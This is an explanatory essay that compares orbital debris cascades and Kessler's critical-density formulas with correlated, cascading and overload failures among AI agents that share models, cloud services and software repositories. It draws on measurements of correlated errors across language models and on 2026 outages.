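# Cascading failure in shared environments: what orbital debris can and cannot teach about many interacting AI agents

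## Satellites in shared orbits and AI agents on shared infrastructure

In a cascading failure, or cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely. Satellites can fail this way because a collision between two of them leaves thousands of pieces, any of which may later hit a third satellite. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler described this process in 1978, and the growth of debris through such a chain of collisions is now called Kessler syndrome. Some researchers worry that failures could also spread among AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, because agents with different owners depend on the same computers, software and websites. Orbital debris may offer lessons about this risk, since space agencies have measured and modelled it for decades, whereas the study of interacting agents is new.

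### Low Earth orbit and its debris

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most satellites fly. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up moves at 7 to 8 km per second and circles the Earth about fifteen times a day. It stays up because it travels sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Because it needs no engine to keep moving, a dead satellite continues to orbit.

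An intact object is a whole satellite or rocket stage, working or dead, and a fragment is a piece from a break-up. Fragments do far more harm than their size suggests because they hit so fast. Orbits cross at all angles, so two objects can collide at a relative speed much higher than the orbital speed of either one. NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the average impact speed at about 10 km per second and the maximum at about 15. At 10 km per second, each gram carries 50,000 joules, roughly twelve times the energy in a gram of TNT.

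An impact breaks a satellite apart if it delivers enough energy per gram of the satellite. The European Space Agency's (ESA's) *Space Debris FAQ* gives the usual threshold as 40 joules per gram, so a fragment of mass *m* striking at speed *v* shatters a satellite of mass *M* when ½*mv*²/*M* exceeds that figure. ESA (2026) uses 355 kg as a representative satellite mass in the May edition of its yearly *Space Environment Report*. A solid aluminium ball 10 cm across weighs about 1.4 kg and, at 10 km per second, would deliver about 200 joules per gram to a satellite of that mass, five times the threshold. A ball 1 cm across weighs a thousandth as much and would deliver 0.2 joules per gram, enough to wreck the part it strikes but far too little to break up the satellite. Most real fragments are lighter than solid balls of the same width, but at the same speed about 280 grams would be enough to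 break up this satellite.

The distinction matters because shattering impacts produce the next round of fragments. A satellite that loses its electronics to a 1 cm piece usually stays whole. Its owner loses the mission, and other operators face a large object that can no longer steer out of the way. NASA rates even smaller debris, millimetres in size, as the highest mission-ending penetration risk for most robotic spacecraft in low Earth orbit.

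The clearest real case is the collision on 10 February 2009 between Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, and Kosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. They hit each other 776 km above Siberia at a relative speed of 11.7 km per second. Brown (2026), in *About 46,000 objects are now tracked around Earth*, cites ESA's count of more than 2,300 fragments large enough to track. Each fragment left with a slightly different velocity, so over time they spread around the whole planet.

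Maps of debris make orbit look full only because the illustrator has to enlarge every dot to make it visible. Brown explains that the danger comes from objects with crossing paths passing through the same busy altitudes repeatedly for decades. A miss today is little evidence that they will miss each other next year.

Drag from the thin air at the altitudes where satellites fly removes debris from orbit. As an object loses energy to drag, it sinks into denser air, loses energy faster, and eventually burns up or falls to the ground. The rate depends on the Sun's activity, which rises and falls over about eleven years. When activity is high, the upper atmosphere heats up and expands, which increases the drag on orbiting objects.

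How long debris stays in orbit depends heavily on altitude. According to NASA, debris below 600 km normally comes down within several years. At 800 km it often takes centuries, and above 1,000 km a thousand years or more. ESA's FAQ describes two deliberate missile strikes that show the contrast. In January 2007 China destroyed its weather satellite Fengyun-1C at 862 km, adding more than 3,300 trackable objects to the American catalogue and increasing its size by a quarter. In February 2008 the United States destroyed its satellite USA-193 at 249 km. The catalogue gained 170 fragments within a month, but none remained by the end of that year.

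Debris has therefore built up where the air is too thin to clear it. ESA's *About space debris* places the highest concentrations between 800 and 1,000 km and near 1,400 km. Most satellites that can manoeuvre orbit lower, between 400 and 600 km, where debris from a break-up would be a serious problem for years before air drag removed most of it.

### The orbital population in 2026

On 2 November 2026 ESA listed about 47,360 tracked objects around the Earth. About 15,800 were working satellites and about 3,800 were satellites that had stopped working. The rest were spent rocket stages, fragments, stray items such as lens covers and astronauts' tools, and many objects that nobody has traced to a launch. Totals vary with the catalogue. NASA gives just over 34,000 for August 2026 from the American surveillance network alone, while ESA's database also draws on a Russian one.

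These totals cover all orbits. ESA published the best breakdown for low Earth orbit in May, with data to the end of 2025. It lists 25,060 catalogued objects, about 15,900 of them intact and about 8,300 of them fragments from identified break-ups, so intact objects outnumber fragments by almost two to one.

The proportions reverse among objects too small for radar to track. ESA estimates the population of these smaller objects with a statistical model, which it checks against radar samples and craters on hardware returned from space. The table gives ESA's latest estimates, for February 2026, and the damage it expects from an object at the lower end of each size range.

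| Size of object | Estimated number, all orbits | Can operators track it and dodge? | Effect on a typical satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 68,450, satellites included | Mostly | Shatters it |
| 1 cm to 10 cm | 1.5 million | Rarely | Disables it |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 230 million | No | Can destroy a subsystem |

Even in the top row the model gives about 21,000 more objects than the catalogue holds.

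Orbital traffic is growing quickly. In its September summary of the 2026 report, ESA (2026) counts more than 300 launches and over 4,000 new satellites in 2025. Around ten objects went up each day, and a little more than three intact ones came down. The agency describes the orbital environment as a finite resource and warns that some orbits are getting crowded. Models are needed to estimate how crowded an orbit must be before collisions become self-sustaining, and the threshold differs a good deal between altitudes.

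No international body can order an operator to deal with orbital debris, and NASA confirms that no treaty covers it. The main space agencies and a United Nations committee have written guidelines, but ESA (2026) notes in the September edition of its report that nations, operators and manufacturers still have to put them into practice. Some nations do so by law. In the United States, two federal agencies regulate debris from commercial launches and satellites, but they have authority only over the companies they license.

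### AI agents and the layers they share

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that "agent" in computing covers almost any software that acts on its own, even the controller of a heating system. Here, "AI agents" means only AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or messages.

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a web page or runs a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it. The person who set the task may see none of these steps.

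Suppose an online shop asks such an agent to repair its payment page. The agent's choices come from a base model that one company trained and many unrelated customers use at the same time. If the model has a blind spot, all their agents have it. The model runs in the cloud, on rented computers in a large provider's data centres, and the shop's website probably does too. To make the repair, the agent downloads ready-made code from a package repository, a public library of software such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. It reaches its tools through a protocol, a common format for requests and replies. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The agent also reads manuals and forum posts on the public web, some of which other agents may have written.

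These five layers (base model, cloud, package repository, tools with their protocols, and public web) make up the shared infrastructure of AI agents. Ordinary software also depends on most of them, so a fault in one can disrupt many services at once. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay published in November 2025 on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, traces the internet outages of that October and November to minor bugs at major providers on which many of the biggest online services depended. A conventional program that loses its connection usually stops with an error, whereas an agent may look for another way to finish the job. Agents also write to some of the layers they read from, so one agent's faulty code or false statement can become another agent's input.

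Agents are much harder to count than satellites, which have launch dates and orbits that radar can check. An agent can start in seconds, run as a thousand copies and vanish when its task ends. Agents also carry no standard identity, though the same essay suggests that governments might encourage a universal ID system for them, similar to the IP addresses that identify computers on the internet. Any total would depend heavily on what one counted as a single agent.

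### The argument from one to the other

Two terms from economics help describe what orbits and digital infrastructure might have in common. A commons is a resource that many parties use, that is hard to keep anyone out of, and that each user can spoil for the rest, such as a fishing ground on the open sea. An externality is harm that an actor's choice causes to others but not to the actor. An operator that abandons a dead satellite at 800 km saves the fuel needed to bring it down, but the risk of collision lasts for centuries and falls on everyone who flies through that band, including future operators. Similarly, a firm that lets its agent publish untested code saves money on testing, and strangers whose agents install the code bear the consequences.

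Low Earth orbit closely fits the definition of a commons, but the infrastructure that AI agents share fits it only in part. The public web comes closest. A cloud service or a base model has an owner who can turn customers away, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the service down. Nobody has that kind of control over the orbital band around 800 km.

Satellites and AI agents both operate in shared environments that no single authority governs. In both, a local failure can spread to parties that did not cause it.

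Little has been written on this comparison, and the closest work uses other analogies. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and many companies' agents respond by starting up servers at rival cloud providers. Agents at those providers interpret the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow service for existing ones. Companies with their own machines switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances. Small investors' trading agents, told to exploit unusual price movements, then throw the stock markets into chaos.

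The author compares this to a flash crash, a sudden plunge in prices that automated traders can make worse by reacting to one another. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an event is. It is useful for its mechanism, which differs from the orbital one because nearly every agent in the story does exactly what its owner wanted, whereas a satellite that passes on damage has itself been smashed.

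Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, take a more systematic approach. They examine how interactions between agents could create systemic risks, meaning risks that could harm a large part of society, and they build detailed scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system. They say research of this kind is only beginning. They draw parallels with finance, pandemics and computer viruses, but warn that the way a failure spreads in one field may be specific to that field. A financial collapse, they write, has a structure of interactions that probably occurs nowhere else, although a pandemic and a computer virus may well share one. Applying conclusions about orbital debris to AI agents is largely an inference across two separate bodies of research. By their reasoning, it needs evidence that failures spread in similar ways in both settings, in addition to the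 three similarities above.

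## Common cause, cascade and overload: three ways many systems fail together

Engineers call failures correlated when systems fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. The term covers any cause. A chain of collisions is only one, and measures that stop it may not work against the others. Before comparing AI agents with satellites, it helps to know which mechanism causes the correlated failures in each.

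### Three mechanisms, and coincidence

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event produces many failures, none of which causes another. A solar storm that damages the electronics of fifty satellites is a common cause. So is a power cut that stops every agent running in one data centre, even if those agents have never exchanged a message.

In a cascade, by contrast, one failure leads to the next, as when debris from a satellite collision hits another satellite. Among AI agents, one agent could publish faulty code, a second could build it into its own product, and a third could rely on that product. Whether the chain grows or dies out depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new failures that each failure directly causes.

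Overload is a kind of cascade in which work moves from a failed part to healthy ones until they fail too. Suppose ten servers share a website's traffic and each runs at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 94% and the site stays up. If two fail, the load on the remaining eight rises to 106% of their capacity. When one of those fails, the load on the other seven rises to 121%, and they soon fail too, although nothing was wrong with them. Spare capacity determines how many failures the system can survive. If the ten servers ran at 50%, five could fail before the others reached their limit.

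In an interview for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, compares overload to a broken traffic light. Cars back up, drivers turn into the side streets, and soon the whole area is gridlocked. Orbital debris has no close counterpart. When a satellite fails, its customers may move to another operator's network, but the extra calls do not break satellites apart and so create no debris.

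Coincidence is the remaining explanation, and people tend to underrate it because they notice clusters and forget quiet weeks. Suppose three online services each have trouble on 5% of mornings, independently. All three would have trouble together about once in 8,000 mornings, or 22 years. But if the public watches ten such services, it would see at least three in trouble together about once in 87 mornings.

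| Explanation | What investigators would find | Would the second system have failed if the first had not? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One faulty part or event that reaches every failed system | Yes | Repair the shared part |
| Cascade | A trail from one failure to the next, such as a fragment or a file | Probably not | Isolate the failed systems |
| Overload | Rising demand on healthy systems before they fail | Not with enough spare capacity | Add capacity or refuse requests |
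| Coincidence | Separate faults and no link | Yes | Repair each fault |

Timing is a weak clue to which kind of failure occurred. Common-cause failures often start together, but a flaw in a shared model may surface in one company's agents a month later than in another's, when they first receive the input that triggers it. A software cascade can finish in seconds. The question in the third column is usually more revealing, but its answer is the same for common cause and coincidence, so telling those two apart also requires a list of what each system depends on.

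That list can be hard to get. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or a website uses it. Commercial secrecy keeps knowledge of the risks inside each company, and nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the system.

These mechanisms also combine. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in financial markets that make similar errors and act on a shared state. In a market, each error can move the price that all the agents read next, so errors with a common cause can contribute to a cascade. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models the two mechanisms separately. It first treats a shared model as a risk that remains no matter how many agents use it, then lets the agents respond to one another, which adds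 further channels of risk.

Attempted repairs could also lead to a cascade. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects companies to let agents handle outages without waiting for a human. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) warns of an outage too complex for the agents, in which their attempted repairs make things worse before anyone steps in. He cites no such case, but his forecast describes a cascade that starts from an ordinary fault.

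### The beta factor

Reliability engineers describe common causes with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause striking all the similar components at once. Let each of *n* components fail with probability *p* on a given day. The probability that all of them fail on the same day is then

P(all fail) = β*p* + (1 − β*p*) × *q*ⁿ, where *q* = (*p* − β*p*) / (1 − β*p*).

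The first term is the probability that the common cause occurs. The second term covers days without it, when each component fails independently with probability *q*.

If 100 agents each fail on 1% of days, and they fail independently, β is zero and the chance that all of them fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If instead a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that hits all of them, β is 0.1. The first term becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is still too small to matter, so all 100 agents should fail together about once every 1,000 days.

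Each agent still fails on 1% of days, and on average one agent in the hundred fails per day in both cases. An operator who watched the β = 0.1 group for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no total failure, in which case the records would look much like those of independent agents. Increasing the group to 1,000 agents would leave the chance of a total failure at 0.001 a day.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this formula to AI systems that review an agent's work. Adding reviewers that share a weakness lowers the chance that a fault escapes all of them, but no further than the probability of the common cause. For reviewers that each miss 10% of faults, the paper derives a β of about 0.46 from data on models from seven vendors. The range expected under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for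 programmable electronics of diverse design.

With the values from the standard, the 100 agents in the example would all fail together once in 2,000 to 20,000 days, or about 5 to 55 years. With 0.46, they would do so once in 217 days. This is only an illustration, since the 0.46 describes missed faults and not breakdowns. The formula also assumes that a common cause always affects all the agents, whereas many real ones affect only part of a population.

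*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy on a working system. Three agents, each built on a different model, read the same official web pages about chemicals and extracted the hazard warnings. A program then kept each warning that a majority reported. For substances with several warnings, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70.

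So voting protected the user from the weakest model but did no better than the best one alone. With only nine chemicals in the test, the ranking could easily change. Whatever the ranking, the program that counts the votes is a shared part, and according to the calculation by Tunctürk and colleagues, a counter that failed 5% of the time would largely cancel voting's advantage over the middle model. Voting also cannot correct the error if an earlier agent gives all three models the same wrong page.

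### Different models, similar mistakes

A company that mixes models from several developers avoids common causes of failure only to the extent that the models fail on different tasks. Researchers have measured how much different models' failures overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against an expected 13%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well the résumé and job description matched in each of 1,800 pairs, and they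 again made similar errors.

This is partly because models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more. In the 71-model collection, a shared developer added about two percentage points, but an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy, a typical difference between models, added more than five. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

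Accuracy complicates such comparisons, since two good models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions, so the measure counts only agreement beyond such a level. It also distinguishes different wrong answers and uses the probability a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

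Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err on the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

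The same paper converts correlation into an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40).

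The difficulty of the questions seems to explain only part of why models make mistakes together. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how often weaker models erred, and the correlation on their main dataset barely changed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed on each item. This explained at most a third of the gap between a panel of nine models and nine independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main test, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

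In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The gap is wide, but its size is approximate because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions.

For shared infrastructure, the most worrying case is every model failing at once, and pairwise correlations do not show how often that happens. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations yet differ in how often all of them are wrong. In his data, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer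 key would also make every model fail at once. Still, Chen also found that models failed together more often than predicted on programming tasks, where the grader ran the code.

Mixing models may therefore buy less protection than their lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula for two models that check the same false claim:

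P(both accept it) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. If both are 10%, independent models would both be fooled by 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 4.2%, and a correlation of 0.26 to 3.3%. Those two correlations are what they measured, by one method, for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. Among the 15 models they tested, changing the family reduced joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by a second method joint errors rose slightly. Picking a more accurate checker would often do more good than picking an unrelated one.

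Mixing models can make their errors nearly independent. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The correlation was this low partly because the small models made many more errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

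Nearly all this evidence comes from models answering one question at a time. An agent can run its code, see an error message and try again, so it may catch a mistake that two models would both make on such a question. It may also act on the mistake before anyone notices it. These tests do not measure how strongly agents' failures correlate over long tasks.

### Monoculture, and the advantage of a single fix

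In an algorithmic monoculture, everyone in a field makes decisions with the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk of losing the entire harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against judging algorithmic monoculture by a quick analogy with agriculture. It examines objections about fairness, individual agency and lost information, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed.

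A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows why the conclusion depends on whose point of view is taken. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

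The results changed when the simulation also let firms compete to fill their posts. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose between them. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models, because the benefit of those models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their similar errors.

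Agents may also adjust how alike they are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates the similarity agents start with from the similarity they adopt or avoid because of incentives. Two trading agents with the same base model might learn to act differently where copying each other is costly. Correlation measured on exam questions would miss such adjustments, whether they make agents more or less alike.

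The strongest practical argument for a shared model is that one fix reaches everyone. A company that hosts a model can correct it for all customers in an afternoon, whereas a farmer can't replace seed mid-season. If a hundred firms each ran their own model with its own flaw, each firm would have to find and repair its flaw separately. With a shared model, one customer's bug report also protects the others.

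This advantage depends on someone noticing the fault, which is less likely when the AI checker has the same blind spot as the agent it checks. The owner must also control the running copies, which is true of a hosted model but not of one that users have downloaded. The repair must be sound, because a faulty update spreads as far as a good one. A shared model can thus reduce the number of separate faults and shorten each one while making the worst day worse. In the example of the 100 agents, if every agent's failure rate halved to 0.5% but β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, all of them would still fail together once every 1,000 days.

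### Three events of 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects the companies' explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error that began at 7:43 Pacific Time and a fix at 8:17. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had some services disrupted for about three and a half hours. It confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners".

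That apology is the best hint of a common cause. If Anthropic or OpenAI rented computers in Memphis, one fault could have reached more than one service. Overload is also conceivable, because people locked out of one chatbot may try another, and OpenAI recorded more errors later. But no provider reported either link, and a routing error is enough to explain OpenAI's first outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was chance or the result of an unseen shared dependency. A list of the Memphis centre's customers and the exact start time of each outage would do much to settle the question. The OpenAI case also illustrates the single fix, since one repair after 34 minutes restored access for users who could have done nothing themselves.

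A much clearer common cause emerged the next month. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, and on 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers would strike before the repairs were made.

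The flaws put a large part of the web at risk through one shared component, and no website had to infect another. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Unlike a power cut, a shared flaw of this sort leaves time to act, because an attacker still has to reach each site. The remedy was slower too, because PHP's developers could publish one fix, but every site's operator had to install it.

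In mid-November, a run of outages at large American organisations set off public alarm about AI. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes most of them. Microsoft's email service went down for nearly a day on 12 November, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. The next day, a router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. A few days later, several applications used by United Airlines pilots went down for half an hour. On 17 November, a classified network at the National Security Agency failed, and officials did not say why. JPMorgan Chase also had trouble, which the bank attributed to an internal software bug, according to Walker.

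The Secretary of Homeland Security suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. The experts Walker interviewed mostly saw separate events, and Fong-Jones said the outages had very little in common. Figures from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about outages, show why there seemed to be a wave. It received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. The outages were larger than usual and close together, but there had been only three major ones over the previous 30 days, when five would be typical.

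Coincidence, then, explains most of the pattern between organisations, but small faults did spread within them. Microsoft named two bugs, one of which had gone undetected for three months. The bugs combined with rising traffic and reduced capacity to overwhelm the servers during recovery, the same kind of overload as in the traffic-light example. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment.

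The disruptions may still be linked. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that companies were patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than before, and officials believe this led to the disruptions. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, so administrators must install patches more often and with less time to test them. This pressure would raise every organisation's risk of an outage in the same months, so failures would cluster even though each had its own bug. It is not a common cause in the strict sense, because no single fault or event struck all the organisations, and fixing Microsoft's bug would not help the FAA.

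## The density at which orbital debris multiplies

Engineers can estimate the reproduction number, R, of an orbital debris cascade from measurements of how many satellites share a region, how large they are, how many heavy fragments a break-up releases, and how fast the air removes those fragments.

*Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (Kessler and Cour-Palais, 1978) likened the growth of a debris belt around the Earth to some theories of how the asteroid belt grew. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) explains why collisions should eventually produce more debris than every other source. Exploding rocket stages add debris in proportion to the number of stages in orbit, while the collision rate grows with the square of the number of objects, because each object can hit any of the others. In 1978 the catalogue held 3,866 objects, and catastrophic collisions, which break a satellite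 apart, were predicted to happen once every 77 years. By 2009 it held about 13,000, and Kessler put the rate at one every eight years.

### Launches, collisions and drag

The simplest model follows two populations in a band of altitudes. Let N be the number of intact objects and F the number of fragments heavy enough to shatter one. Launches add intact objects, collisions turn intact objects into fragments, and drag removes both. In equations:

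dN/dt = L − N/T − cN² − bNF

dF/dt = n₀(cN² + bNF) − F/τ

The left-hand sides are the changes per year. L is the number of launches, T is the average time an intact object stays in the band, and τ (tau) is the average time a fragment stays. The term cN² is the number of satellites that break up each year by hitting one another, and bNF is the number that break up when fragments hit them. Each break-up releases n₀ heavy fragments.

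To find the threshold, consider a single fragment. It shatters bN satellites a year on average, a number far below one. Over the τ years before it decays, it shatters bNτ of them, and each releases n₀ new fragments. So one fragment leads, on average, to

R = n₀bNτ

new ones. At R = 1, each fragment just replaces itself before drag removes it. The same R is also the average number of further break-ups that one break-up directly causes, since n₀ fragments each shatter bNτ satellites.

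Suppose operators keep N constant by replacing every satellite they lose. Collisions between satellites add fragments at a slow, steady rate. Each generation of fragments produces R times as many in the next, so the total is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), times the number that collisions between satellites would sustain alone. The cascade doubles the number of fragments at R = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at R = 0.9, and at R = 1 the sum has no limit.

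Only drag makes a safe population possible. If nothing ever came down, τ would be infinite. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in a longer paper also called *The Kessler Syndrome*, note that even two objects kept in crossing orbits would then be unstable.

### The formula for the critical number

Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001), in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, turned this reasoning into a formula. A satellite has a target area σ_f for fragments approaching at relative speed V. The band is a shell of radius a, measured from the Earth's centre, and thickness h, so its volume is 4πa²h. One fragment therefore hits one satellite at a rate b = σ_fV/(4πa²h). The fragment takes τ = h/s years to sink through the band at speed s. Multiplying b by τ cancels h, because a thicker band spreads the satellites out but also holds the fragment for longer.

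The sinking speed comes from the physics of drag: s = aρC_DV_o(A/m). Setting R = 1 and solving for N gives the runaway threshold:

N_runaway = 4πa³ρC_DV_o(A/m) / (n₀WVσ_f)

Lewis and Kessler (2025), in a reassessment with the same main title, updated several of the values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2025 reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| a | Distance from the Earth's centre | Altitude plus about 6,378 km |
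| ρ | Density of the air | Depends on altitude and solar activity |
| C_D | Drag coefficient | 2.2 |
| V_o | Orbital speed | About 7.5 km per second |
| A/m | Area of a fragment per unit of its mass | 1 m² per 102 kg |
| n₀ | Heavy fragments from one break-up | 112 |
| W | Correction for slightly oval orbits | 1.1 |
| V | Average relative speed | 7.5 km per second |
| σ_f | Target area for a fragment | 18 m² |

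The numerator of the formula describes how fast drag clears fragments, and the denominator describes how fast collisions make them. At 800 km, with average solar activity, the air density is roughly 10⁻¹⁴ kg per cubic metre. A typical heavy fragment there sinks about 360 metres a year, and the formula gives a runaway threshold of about 450 intact objects. At that threshold, a fragment has slightly less than a 1% chance of ever shattering an intact object. That is enough to sustain the cascade, because each breakup releases 112 more fragments.

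Air density, the most important factor when comparing altitudes, falls about tenfold between 600 and 800 km, and the threshold falls with it. Fragments sink from higher bands into lower ones, so the two studies count all intact objects from a given altitude up to 1,020 km. A collision at 900 km is a long-term problem for satellites at 700 km, but one at 500 km hardly affects them.

Estimates of the number of heavy fragments, n₀, come from tests and accidents. In 1985 the US Air Force destroyed an 850 kg satellite called P-78 with a 16 kg projectile. At the threshold of 40 joules per gram, a fragment must weigh at least 0.68 kg to shatter a satellite of that mass at 10 km per second. Radar had catalogued 68 pieces that heavy. After allowing for those it had missed, and checking against a laboratory test, Kessler and Anz-Meador settled on 90. Lewis and Kessler examined six satellites broken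 up in orbit or in laboratories and found between 25 and 145 heavy fragments from each. They discounted the lowest figure, from Iridium 33, because only part of that satellite may have been involved in the collision. The median of the other five is 112.

The second threshold asks a more modest question: will the fragments already in orbit increase in number? The formula is

N_unstable = N_runaway × σ_f / (σ_f + kσ_i),

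where σ_i is the target area when two intact objects meet and k is the number of intact objects per heavy fragment. With σ_i = 60 m² and k = 2, the unstable threshold is 13% of the runaway threshold, or about 60 objects in the 800 km example.

Below the unstable threshold, satellites may still break up, but the number of fragments tends to fall. Between the two thresholds, it rises and eventually levels off. Above the runaway threshold, it rises without leveling off. "Unstable" therefore means only that the number of fragments tends to rise. A band could stop being unstable simply because its fragments had already multiplied to the level where their number stops rising.

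### The regions above the thresholds

Kessler and Anz-Meador applied the formulas to the catalogue of February 1999, when just over 1,000 intact objects orbited below 1,020 km. They found that two regions exceeded the runaway threshold, one from 800 to 970 km and another from 1,300 to 1,420 km. Much wider regions exceeded the unstable threshold.

The lower runaway region depended on an assumption about how spent rocket stages break up in high-speed collisions. Stages made up about half the intact objects, but nobody had data on such breakups. If stages break up in collisions as they do in explosions, they release fewer heavy fragments, and those fragments fall sooner. In a best case that excluded stages, no region below 1,020 km was above the runaway threshold, though parts remained unstable.

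By March 2025 there were more than 12,000 intact objects below 1,020 km. Lewis and Kessler found that the population was at or above the runaway threshold at nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 km. Their new values for the fragments had barely moved the thresholds, so almost all of the change came from the extra satellites. Ignoring rocket stages no longer made much difference, because satellites now dominate the population and are on average slightly larger than stages.

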